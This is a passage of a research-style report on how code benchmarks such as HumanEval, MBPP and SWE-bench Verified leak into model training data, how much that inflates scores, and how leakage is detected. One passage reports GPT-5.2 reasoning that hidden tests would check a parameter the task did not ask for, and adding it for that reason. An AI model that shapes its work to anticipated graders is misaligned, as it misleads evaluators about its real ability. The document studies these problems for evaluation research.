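Keeping a benchmark private closes most of these routes, but a company that both writes a benchmark and trains models can still let the benchmark's tasks into its training data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has an internal benchmark called CursorBench. Epoch AI describes its tasks as ambiguous, spread over several files and drawn from real sessions with the tool. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record what they ask a model to do and the pull requests they then submit, which serve as the answers. The tasks come from internal code partly to reduce the risk of contamination.

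In 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Accepted pull requests become part of a project's code, so a snapshot can contain the answers to CursorBench tasks, though not necessarily the engineers' requests.

Cursor acknowledged that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage, said the exact size was unclear, and left CursorBench off the chart of results. The effect may have been modest, since Cursor replaces the tasks every two to three months and some could be newer than the snapshot. Cursor also removed the data for future models and started a larger update of the benchmark. It has since reported that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. Outsiders could hardly have found the problem, because both the code and the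 training data were private.

### Searching a corpus for known solutions

When developers publish their training data, anyone can search it. Riddell and colleagues searched the GitHub code in The Pile, a large public text collection, and the Python files in StarCoderData, which StarCoderBase was trained on. They looked for HumanEval and MBPP reference implementations rather than task descriptions, partly because code follows a strict grammar and is easier to compare.

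Their first measure was edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. HumanEval's reference for incr_list is `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, and Codex's answer was `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The two are four edits apart, two to delete the parentheses and two to change `e` to `i`. The researchers moved a window the length of the reference through each file, one character at a time, and converted the distance at each position into a similarity score up to 100.

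For each problem, they kept the 500 closest matches and compared these again with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' programs. Dolos turns each program into a syntax tree, which represents how its parts fit together, such as an addition inside a loop inside a function. Variable names and spacing don't affect the comparison. The final score was the higher of the two similarities.

Each measure catches cases that the other misses. One program in StarCoderData was nearly identical to an MBPP solution, but most of it was commented out, and Python ignores comments. Its text similarity was 91 and its tree similarity was 0. In another case, MBPP's reference solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the program in the corpus applies the same check to something called a graph. Because the names differ, the text similarity was only 79, but the tree similarity was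 93.

Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if either similarity reached 100.

| Benchmark | Solutions found in The Pile | Solutions found in StarCoderData |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% (20 of 164) | 18.9% (31 of 164) |
| MBPP | 3.6% (18 of 500) | 20.8% (104 of 500) |

The figures for StarCoderData are notable because its developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings of text.

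Riddell and colleagues treat these percentages as minimums. They searched for only one solution per problem and only in part of each corpus, so they would have missed a different correct program or one written in Java. But the method also overcounts, because short functions, such as an MBPP solution that returns n − 1, often have the same structure as unrelated code by chance. The researchers acknowledge that some perfect matches were false.

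The team also estimated that comparing MBPP's text with StarCoderData's Python files alone would take 520,000 hours of processor time, or about 59 years on one processor.

### Searching for the same task in other words

A search that starts from similar text will miss a program that solves the same task in a different way. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a benchmark item, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the benchmark item.

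The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data was too large to search in full, so they took a 1% random sample from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated.

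Texts with close embeddings can still describe different tasks, so the team had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each training task was the same as the benchmark task or included it. For each benchmark problem, Flash checked up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems in a test set from the contest site Codeforces. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one.

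One MBPP problem requires a function that flattens a nested list, so that 1, [2, 3] becomes 1, 2, 3. The reference implementation keeps a stack of lists still to process and repeatedly takes the last item. For this list it collects 3, 2, 1 and reverses the result at the end. The search found another function in Olmo 3's data, with a docstring that describes its input as a list that may contain other lists and its output as a flattened list of all the elements. Without its comments, the central part reads:

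```
for element in nested_list:
    if isinstance(element, list):
        flattened_list.extend(flatten_nested_list(element))
    else:
        flattened_list.append(element)
```

This version works from left to right. When it reaches an inner list, it calls itself to flatten that list first. The two programs share almost no text and have different syntax trees, but a model that has learned either one can solve the MBPP problem.

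The duplicates take several forms. Spiesberger and colleagues had a model classify 2,350 of them.

| Form of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| The opposite question, with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general task that includes the benchmark task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
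| A different task with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group is also the most debatable. One MBPP problem is to find the greatest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and one of its duplicates is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a programmer still has to notice that. A stricter definition of a duplicate would exclude some of these pairs and lower the totals.

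The judge also made mistakes when the team tested it on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task was more general than the benchmark task. It also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their totals are lower bounds, but false positives accumulate in this design because the judge examined up to 500 pairs per problem and a single positive was enough to count the problem. At a 5% error rate, that would produce about 25 false positives per problem before the second model's check.

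For about 90% of MBPP problems, the single closest text was already a duplicate, so the MBPP result doesn't depend on those errors. For Codeforces, the figure was only 28.4%, so its 75.9% result depends more on the accuracy of the two judges.

These duplicates can exist without anyone having copied MBPP, because its problems are basic by design and programmers often write code for tasks such as flattening a list. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *TRACER* that such trivial tasks should not count as leakage, and their search tool discards them. Discarding them is sensible when deciding whether a benchmark has leaked into a corpus, but less helpful when interpreting a score, since a model can benefit from training on examples of a common task wherever they came from.

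Di and colleagues also grade how closely two tasks match, rather than labeling them only as duplicates or non-duplicates. Suppose the benchmark task is to return the largest number in a list. A reworded version is functionally identical, and a version that also asks for the number's position is nearly identical. Shared logic ranks below both and covers tasks that have different goals but rely on the same method.

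They labelled 540 pairs of tasks by hand and tested several search methods on them. A version of Riddell and colleagues' method found 57% of the pairs that overlapped at any grade, while TRACER found 91%. The comparison favours TRACER because nearly half of the overlapping pairs shared only their logic, and the older method was not designed to find those.

### Why decontamination misses so much

Decontamination means removing benchmark material from training data before training. Most developers who describe their procedure look for matching text, usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The team behind daVinci-Dev, for example, joins each HumanEval prompt to its reference solution and lists every different run of 13 tokens. It does the same for each training text and calculates

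leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

where G_e is the set of 13-grams in one text and G_x the set in the other. A ratio of 1 means that every 13-gram of the first text also appears in the second.

Small edits lower this ratio quickly. A benchmark item of 100 tokens contains 88 runs of 13 consecutive tokens. Changing one token in the middle breaks 13 of those runs. Changing every thirteenth token takes seven edits and breaks all 88. In a short function, renaming a variable that appears on every line can have nearly the same effect.

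Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters, along with some standard methods, to the semantic duplicates they had found.

| Filter | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
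| Approximate text matching plus 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Embeddings designed for code | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed only about one in 200 of the MBPP duplicates. These rates don't apply to leaked material in general, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the easiest cases, and because a text filter cannot detect a different task that uses the same algorithm. The table does show that a developer can apply a standard filter, report the data as decontaminated, and still train on reworded versions of most of a benchmark.

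Developers sometimes miss exact copies too. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Researchers could find the error only because the team had published its data, so it doesn't suggest that Olmo 3 is worse than models trained on private data.

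Of the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed, only Gemini 2.5's report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details. The others relied on matching text, and those that used n-grams set the length at 10 to 20 tokens.

Text filters also remove harmless code. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, reports a filter that deleted any file sharing 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. It removed 907 of 404,720 files. Most contained short, common pieces of code rather than copied solutions, and 380 of them matched the same routine way of splitting a list in PHP. The developers accepted this because they preferred losing some good files to keeping a leaked one.

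The same choice would come up more often with a filter based on meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise duplicates of MBPP problems, using the judge's decisions as examples. On 560 new pairs, it caught 125 of the 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 420. A quarter of those pairs were duplicates, whereas the team estimates that only about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At the same error rates, the classifier would find three or four duplicates in 10,000 examples and wrongly flag about 71 others. The real number of false flags would probably be lower, because the non-duplicates in the test came from unusually close matches.

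## How much leakage raises a score

A leaked problem raises a model's score only if the model would have failed it without the leak. Inflation is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without leakage. Measuring it exactly would mean removing the leaked material, training the same model again and testing both versions. Riddell and colleagues describe this as the ideal experiment, but they could not afford to run it. Researchers instead compare a model's results on leaked and clean problems, or deliberately add test problems to a model's training data and see how its results change.

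### Splitting a score into clean and leaked parts

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's problems has leaked. If a model solves a share a of the clean problems and a share b of the leaked ones, its score is

S = (1 − c)a + cb

Riddell and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoderBase, an open code model, and found perfect matches for the reference solutions to 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model solved 50 of the 164 problems, or 30.5%. It solved 30 of the 133 problems without a match, or 22.6%, so it must have solved 20 of the 31 with one, or about 65%. With c = 31/164 = 0.189, the formula gives 0.811 × 0.226 + 0.189 × 0.645 = 0.305, the original score.

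This is only bookkeeping. To get from it to inflation, imagine a twin of the model that trained on the same data without the leaked material, and call its pass rates a₀ and b₀ and its score S₀. Then

S − S₀ = (1 − c)(a − a₀) + c(b − b₀)

The part with *a* covers any help that leaked problems give on clean ones, and the part with *b* covers help on the leaked problems themselves. If we assume for now that leakage doesn't help on clean problems, the inflation depends on how many of the 31 problems the twin would have solved.

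| Leaked problems the twin would solve | Inflation of StarCoderBase's score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2 points |
| 7 of 31, about the same rate as on clean problems | 7.9 points |
| 20 of 31, as many as StarCoderBase | 0 points |

Riddell and colleagues drop the matched problems and report 22.6% as the model's decontaminated accuracy. Treating the 7.9-point difference as inflation assumes the case in the middle row.

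The formula also limits how much a strong model can gain. A model that would solve 95% of the leaked problems without help can gain at most five percentage points on them. Given their results on much harder tests, today's leading models could probably solve nearly all of HumanEval without having seen it. Leakage should therefore add little to their HumanEval scores now, but it could add more on harder benchmarks, where they would solve fewer problems without help.

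### Leaked problems may be easier or harder than the rest

Short, common functions are more likely to appear in training data and are also easier to write, so a model could do better on leaked problems even if it had learned nothing from the leak.

Riddell and colleagues also measured the effect of removing problems with close but imperfect matches. We can use their figures to calculate how StarCoderBase did on four groups of HumanEval problems.

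| Highest similarity found in the training data | Problems | Solved by StarCoderBase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| Above 90 but below 100 | 34 | 15 (44%) |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| 80 or lower | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The model did much better on problems with very close matches. But it also did better on problems with no close match than on those with a moderately close one, so similarity alone can't explain the scores.

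The team checked whether the length of the reference solution could explain the results and found no apparent correlation between length and either similarity or accuracy. This is some evidence that the matched problems are not just the short ones, but they could still be easier, because length is a crude measure of difficulty.

A better check uses a second model trained on different data. CodeGen-NL was trained on The Pile, which contained matches for only two of the 104 MBPP problems found in StarCoderBase's training data. If those 104 problems were unusually easy, CodeGen-NL should have done well on them too.

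| Model | The 104 MBPP problems StarCoderBase had seen | The other 396 |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL, 16 billion parameters | 11.5% | 21.7% |

StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on MBPP as a whole, and dropping the 104 leaked problems lowers its score by 7.8 points. This drop probably understates the inflation, because CodeGen-NL did worse on those problems than on the rest, which suggests they are harder. If they would have been harder in the same proportion for a copy of StarCoderBase trained without the leak, the inflation would be about 11 points. CodeGen-NL is much weaker at code, though, so its failures are only a rough guide to what StarCoderBase would have found hard.

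The same check works less well on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with matches in The Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data, also had matches in StarCoderBase's data. The published totals still give a partial answer. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 problems with matches in StarCoderBase's data. It solved 12 of the 20 with matches in The Pile, so at most 12 of those 15 successes came from the 16 shared problems. It therefore solved at least 3 (20%) of the 15 problems with matches only in StarCoderBase's data, but at most 9 (7%) of the 129 with matches in neither dataset.

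These numbers are small, but they suggest that HumanEval's leaked problems were easier to begin with. If so, 7.9 points is too high an estimate for HumanEval, while the nearly identical figure for MBPP is too low.

Researchers often report the gap between leaked and clean problems without checking whether the leaked problems were easier. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems in APPS on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. Much of the leaked material came from GitHub collections of solutions to problems on LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and the comparison does not adjust for difficulty, so the leaked problems may have been easier.

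The pattern of successes also looks unlike memorisation. With three attempts the model solved 13.3% of the leaked problems, three times its first-attempt rate, as happens when a model solves almost no problem more than once. A model that had memorised a solution would probably produce it more often.

Leakage can also raise a score very little even when the ratio is large. Even if 10.8% of APPS had leaked, the share *LessLeak-Bench* reports, the full 3.5-point gap would add less than 0.4 points to the overall score.

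Leakage may affect some benchmarks less than researchers assumed. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) defines "memorization advantage" as the difference in a model's performance between seen and unseen data, and estimates it from how sensitive the model is to changes in the prompt. Across eight code models, the estimates were unexpectedly low for Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, and CVE-Fixes, a collection of security repairs. The models may have learned little from the leaked fixes, or what they learned may have survived the changes to the prompt.

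### Leaking problems on purpose

An experimenter who adds leaked problems to the training data can compare the same model with and without them, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't affect the comparison. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early and extreme version of this experiment in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a language model to rewrite test problems, changing the names, style and implementation of the code. If a standard filter still detected a rewritten problem, the model rewrote it again. They also translated the HumanEval problems into other programming languages. Then they trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open code model from Meta, on each version and tested them on the original HumanEval.

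| Extra training material | CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |
| HumanEval reworded, in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0% in the same comparison, so a small model could outscore it by training on duplicates that a text filter would have missed. But every problem had a duplicate, and the added training data contained nothing else. The experiment shows how much duplicates can raise a score, and accidental leakage would normally raise it much less.

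In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains when they fine-tuned four models with up to 3 billion parameters on material from eight code benchmarks.

| Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 59.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Phi-2 | 30.5% | 48.8% |
| CodeGemma | 20.7% | 32.9% |

On EvoCodeBench, where the model has to write functions that fit into existing projects, the best score rose only from 1.8% to 5.6%. The models may have stayed far from 100% partly because the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect per leaked problem is hard to work out because the team's main procedure leaks a quarter of each benchmark, while the table gives one score for the whole benchmark. Some of the gain may also come from learning the benchmark's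 format, which the models could have learned from other exercises in the same format.

Real leakage usually happens earlier, when a few copies of a benchmark are mixed into a huge amount of other text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* using MATH, a test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training text. On MATH, as with code, the model has to write a complete solution instead of choosing from a list.

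Models trained on up to ten copies of the test scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers erased the gains at every level of contamination tested, because the models had learned the text of the solutions but no usable mathematics.

Sampling more randomly also removed much of the gain. Raising the temperature from 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model, with 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

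The chance of reproducing a memorised solution exactly falls quickly as the solution gets longer. If a model reproduces each token with a probability of 99%, its chance of reproducing 100 tokens without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 400 tokens, it is under 2%. Recall is more likely on HumanEval because its reference solutions are often only a few lines long, and because many testers always take the most probable token.

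The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't carry over to large code models. In the biggest of these experiments, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text, while the copies of HumanEval on GitHub would be a far smaller share of a corpus with trillions of tokens. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and even the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

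Later training can reduce the effect of leakage. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text made contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, though it made clean models better. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set but hurt those trained on more, apparently because the more contaminated models forgot some of the solutions they had memorised.

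In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of leakage also faded in code. They trained a small GPT-2 model on data that included test descriptions paired with their code. When they tested it straight away, its output was much closer to the reference code than a clean model's. After fine-tuning on many other examples, the two models no longer differed significantly.

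The same study tested which parts of a problem have to leak to raise a score. The researchers used two larger models with public training data, StarCoder and LLaMA, and built tests from code in that data. They also made copies of each test with different function and variable names. When the training data contained a description directly before the code, the models' output was 6% to 22% more similar to the reference on the original tests than on the renamed copies. When the training data contained only the code and the researchers wrote a new description, the models did not do significantly better on the original tests.

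This supports the view that a docstring and its solution distort scores most when they leak together. A search for solutions alone, like the one by Riddell and colleagues, may therefore count many matches that barely helped the model. But the evidence is indirect, because the study measured text similarity, and wrong programs can closely resemble correct ones.

### When clean problems benefit too

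The arithmetic so far has assumed that training on leaked problems doesn't improve a model's score on clean ones. Spiesberger and colleagues tested that assumption by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a set of MBPP problems and then testing it on both halves. One run used exact duplicates and another used semantic duplicates. A third used texts from Olmo 3's own training data that resembled MBPP problems without duplicating them. They also tested on HumanEval to see whether any gain extended to another benchmark.

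| Fine-tuning material | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The team gives a single starting score for MBPP, which appears here for both halves.)

Exact duplicates raised scores almost only on the problems the model had trained on. Semantic duplicates helped less there but nearly as much on the other half, and HumanEval rose by almost 12 points. Each score has a standard error between 3 and 4 points, so the 7-point gain on the other half could partly be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 17-point gain from exact duplicates.

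These results show that comparing leaked problems with clean ones can underestimate the effect of leakage. With semantic duplicates, the score across both halves was about 54.4%, or 8 points above the starting score. An outsider who removed the duplicated half would see 53.6% on the rest and conclude that leakage had added less than one point. With exact duplicates, the outsider would detect 7 of the 9.5 points that leakage added. Removing leaked problems from a benchmark therefore corrects the score only if leakage did not also raise scores on the remaining problems.

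Olmo 3 had trained on semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem before the experiment began. The table shows only the gains from further duplicates, and the starting score of 46.4% may already be somewhat inflated.

The fine-tuning runs also used far more duplicates than a developer would normally pick up by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount, using their estimated rate for MBPP of 4 duplicates per problem in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that contains no code, because Olmo 3's data held no natural duplicates of it. They mixed 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 problems, with 9,500 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 problems, which had no duplicates, than the same models did after clean training.

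Part of that gap for Olmo 3 appeared because the clean version's score on those problems fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the later passes. Alibaba's two Qwen models showed a clearer advantage by the fifth pass. Nobody has shown the same effect for code at this rate. Results also varied considerably between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points.

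### Recall, unstated requirements and practice

Leaked material can raise a model's score in three ways. The model may recall a solution, know a requirement that the tests check but the task doesn't mention, or have practised that type of task. Changing the problem affects the results differently in each case.

| What the model gained | The leaked problem | The same problem in other words | New problems of the same type |
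|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised solution | Higher | Higher only if the memory survives the change | No change |
| An unstated requirement | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Practice | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Schaeffer and colleagues' small models fit the table's row for memorised solutions and show memorisation in its most fragile form. CodeLlama's gains from reworded problems must have involved more than repeating the exact text, because the filter kept the training and test versions from sharing long passages. Olmo 3's gains on the other half of MBPP seem to come from practice.

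Unstated requirements matter most on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. In the February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these, a Django task, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for.

Before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and inferred that its copy of the project probably dated from just before that. It then decided to add the parameter, writing that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." According to OpenAI, the model's information about the parameter came from Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

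The model therefore didn't need to have seen SWE-bench or the original fix. A developer could remove every gold patch from the training data and still leave the release notes in, because they are ordinary documentation. A programmer working on Django before the fix could not have read those notes.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so this kind of knowledge could have added at most 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score through them. The real figure may be lower, because GPT-5.2 may have passed some of the tasks just by making the same choices as the original programmer, as other agents did on a few tasks that Aggarwal and Hu examined. OpenAI concluded that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed because they have extra information. The Django case shows that this can happen, but OpenAI did not compare the model with a version that lacked the information.

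This kind of inflation can even make a score more accurate. Suppose a model would have repaired Django correctly but given the parameter a different name from the one the test expects. Without the leaked name, the model would wrongly fail the test. But the leak distorts comparisons between models. Two equally good models will get different scores if only one trained on the release notes, even though neither will have future release notes to draw on when it works on a new project.

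### Whether practice should count

One can object that practice is ordinary learning. A person who has written hundreds of small functions is better at writing the next one, and that isn't considered cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, in which AI development aims to bring all common tasks into the training data. A model that has practised everything its users need is useful even if it handles unfamiliar tasks badly.

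They accept the point but reply that testing normally assumes the test problems are separate from the training data, so anyone who drops that assumption should say so. They add that even a model that is good at filling in the gaps between familiar examples may not match one that can handle new kinds of problems.

The objection is strong for MBPP. Programmers need to flatten lists and count characters, so a model that learns to do this from similar exercises has learned something useful. The rise in HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0% supports this, because the fine-tuning used duplicates of MBPP problems only. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean gains that spread within a benchmark but not to related ones, and their MBPP result doesn't fit that description.

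It is weaker when people use the score to predict something else. For example, Matton and colleagues got a gain on HumanEval from evol-instruct, but it did not extend to the harder problems in LBPP. A company that took the higher HumanEval score as a sign of general programming ability would have been misled, whether the gain came from memory or practice. Safety thresholds raise the same problem, because they concern what a model can do in work that no benchmark covers.

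The measured inflation also depends on what the twin model trains on instead of the leaked problems. If the developer just deletes them, the twin gets less practice, and the measured inflation includes all the benefit of that practice. If the developer replaces them with other exercises of the same type, the measured inflation includes only the advantage specific to the benchmark.

The similar texts in the MBPP experiment come close to such a replacement, and they raised the score on the other half of MBPP by only 2.4 points, well within the margin of error. They may not have been a perfectly fair substitute, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the duplicates, and good answers could help with any problem. But the exact duplicates also included its answers and did not raise the HumanEval score.

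### Whether rankings change

Inflation matters less for choosing between models if it raises every score by the same amount. The evidence on whether it does seems to conflict. Riddell and colleagues compared StarCoderBase with CodeGen-NL and Pythia, another family of open models trained on The Pile. Removing matched problems didn't change the order of the three on HumanEval or MBPP at any level of similarity they tried, but it did change the gaps between them. On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9 when they removed every problem with a similarity above 80.

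Matton and colleagues compared 28 models on HumanEval and LBPP. They found that the models ranked differently on the two benchmarks and contrasted this with the earlier result.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1st to 5th |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2nd to 2nd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3rd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8th to 14th |
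| Qwen 2 72B | 74% | 42% | 11th to 7th |

Some of this movement is probably noise. LBPP has 161 problems, so a score near the middle of the range has a standard error of about 4 points. Claude 3 Haiku fell six places, but it scored only 6 points below the model in 8th place on LBPP. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why Mistral Large led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 14 on LBPP.

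Leakage is only one explanation for that swing. LBPP's problems were selected because a strong model had failed to solve them, so a model that is good at easy problems and weak at hard ones would drop in rank without any leakage. A model would see a similar drop if its developer had picked the version with the best HumanEval score. Scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated across all 28 models.

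The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because leakage can reverse the order of two models only if the weaker one gains more from it, by more than the true gap between them. Riddell and colleagues compared three model families, and StarCoderBase was far ahead of the other two. CodeGen-NL and Pythia were less than 2 points apart on MBPP, but they had trained on the same corpus and so had probably seen the same problems. Riddell and colleagues acknowledged that a general conclusion might require a study with more models.

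Fine-tuning results from Zhao and colleagues show that leakage can change which model ranks higher. Without leaked material, DeepSeek-Coder scores 59.7% on HumanEval and Qwen2.5-Coder scores 48.7%. If only Qwen2.5-Coder trains on leaked problems, its score rises to 60.4%, slightly above DeepSeek-Coder's. If both do, DeepSeek-Coder leads again, by 68.2% to 60.4%.

Among the best current models, much less leakage would be enough to change the ranking. About four problems separate o4-mini from GPT-5 on HumanEval, so a handful of solutions that appeared in only one model's training data could determine which scores higher.

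## How leakage is detected from a model's answers

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for copies of a benchmark the way researchers searched The Pile and Olmo 3's data. They can look for leakage only in the model's answers and, for some models, the probabilities behind them. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the tester measures | Sign of leakage | What else could produce it |
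|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on request | How much of a problem or fix the model recites from a hint | Correct details that the hint doesn't contain | A good guess, or knowledge of the project's public code |
| Similarity to the reference | Overlap between the model's solution and the reference | Near-identical text, especially in comments | A task with one natural solution |
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model finds the benchmark's text | Text that is unusually predictable, or that examples fail to make more so | Simple text, or training on similar material |
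| Changed tasks | Scores on the original and on an equivalent version | A lower score on the changed version | A change that made the task harder |

An answer is stronger evidence of leakage when clean models would rarely produce it. Suppose 95% of contaminated models and 80% of clean ones would write the same line for a simple function. Seeing that line multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If only 1% of clean models would write it, seeing it multiplies the odds by 95.

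### Asking a model to recite the fix

Matton and colleagues tested recall by giving a model the beginnings of HumanEval prompts. In February 2026, OpenAI automated a more persistent version of this test for SWE-bench Verified, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. OpenAI wanted to avoid questioning reasoning models, and acknowledged that the three models it questioned probably differ in ability.

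GPT-5 had the problem's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details from the model being tested, and could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of that model's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used earlier answers to choose its next approach.

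GPT-5 had the answers when it asked the questions, so it could have revealed them. For each strong case, a second judge checked that it had not revealed too much, and OpenAI's researchers read the examples they published.

The most convincing example is a bug in the web framework Django that allowed usernames to end in a line break. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. GPT-5 prompted Gemini to produce the task text and the patch for the ID django__django-11099. Gemini returned both changed lines correctly, with the right file and line numbers.

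Nobody could work out the bug from a project name and a number, so the fix was almost certainly in Gemini's training data. It may have come from Django's own pull requests rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

OpenAI's other two examples are weaker. In one, GPT-5.2 received the hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" and proposed returning early if either the username or the password was missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, and the new condition is identical, including the password, which the hint did not mention. But GPT-5.2 put the condition before the code that checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as an email field, so its version would turn away users who log in that way. The real fix puts the condition after that check.

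Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the public project before the fix existed, and an agent attempting the task would find them in its copy of the code. The answer shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It didn't publish the number of strong cases. It also didn't publish results for problems newer than the models, which would have shown how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

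The same probe found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but it was much rarer and milder, and no model recited a complete gold patch. Leading questions or lenient judges should have affected both benchmarks, so they probably don't explain the difference. Patch length may explain part of it. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes in its refactoring tasks are about twice as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. A typical Pro patch is therefore roughly 15 times as long as a Verified one, which makes it much harder to recite without a mistake.

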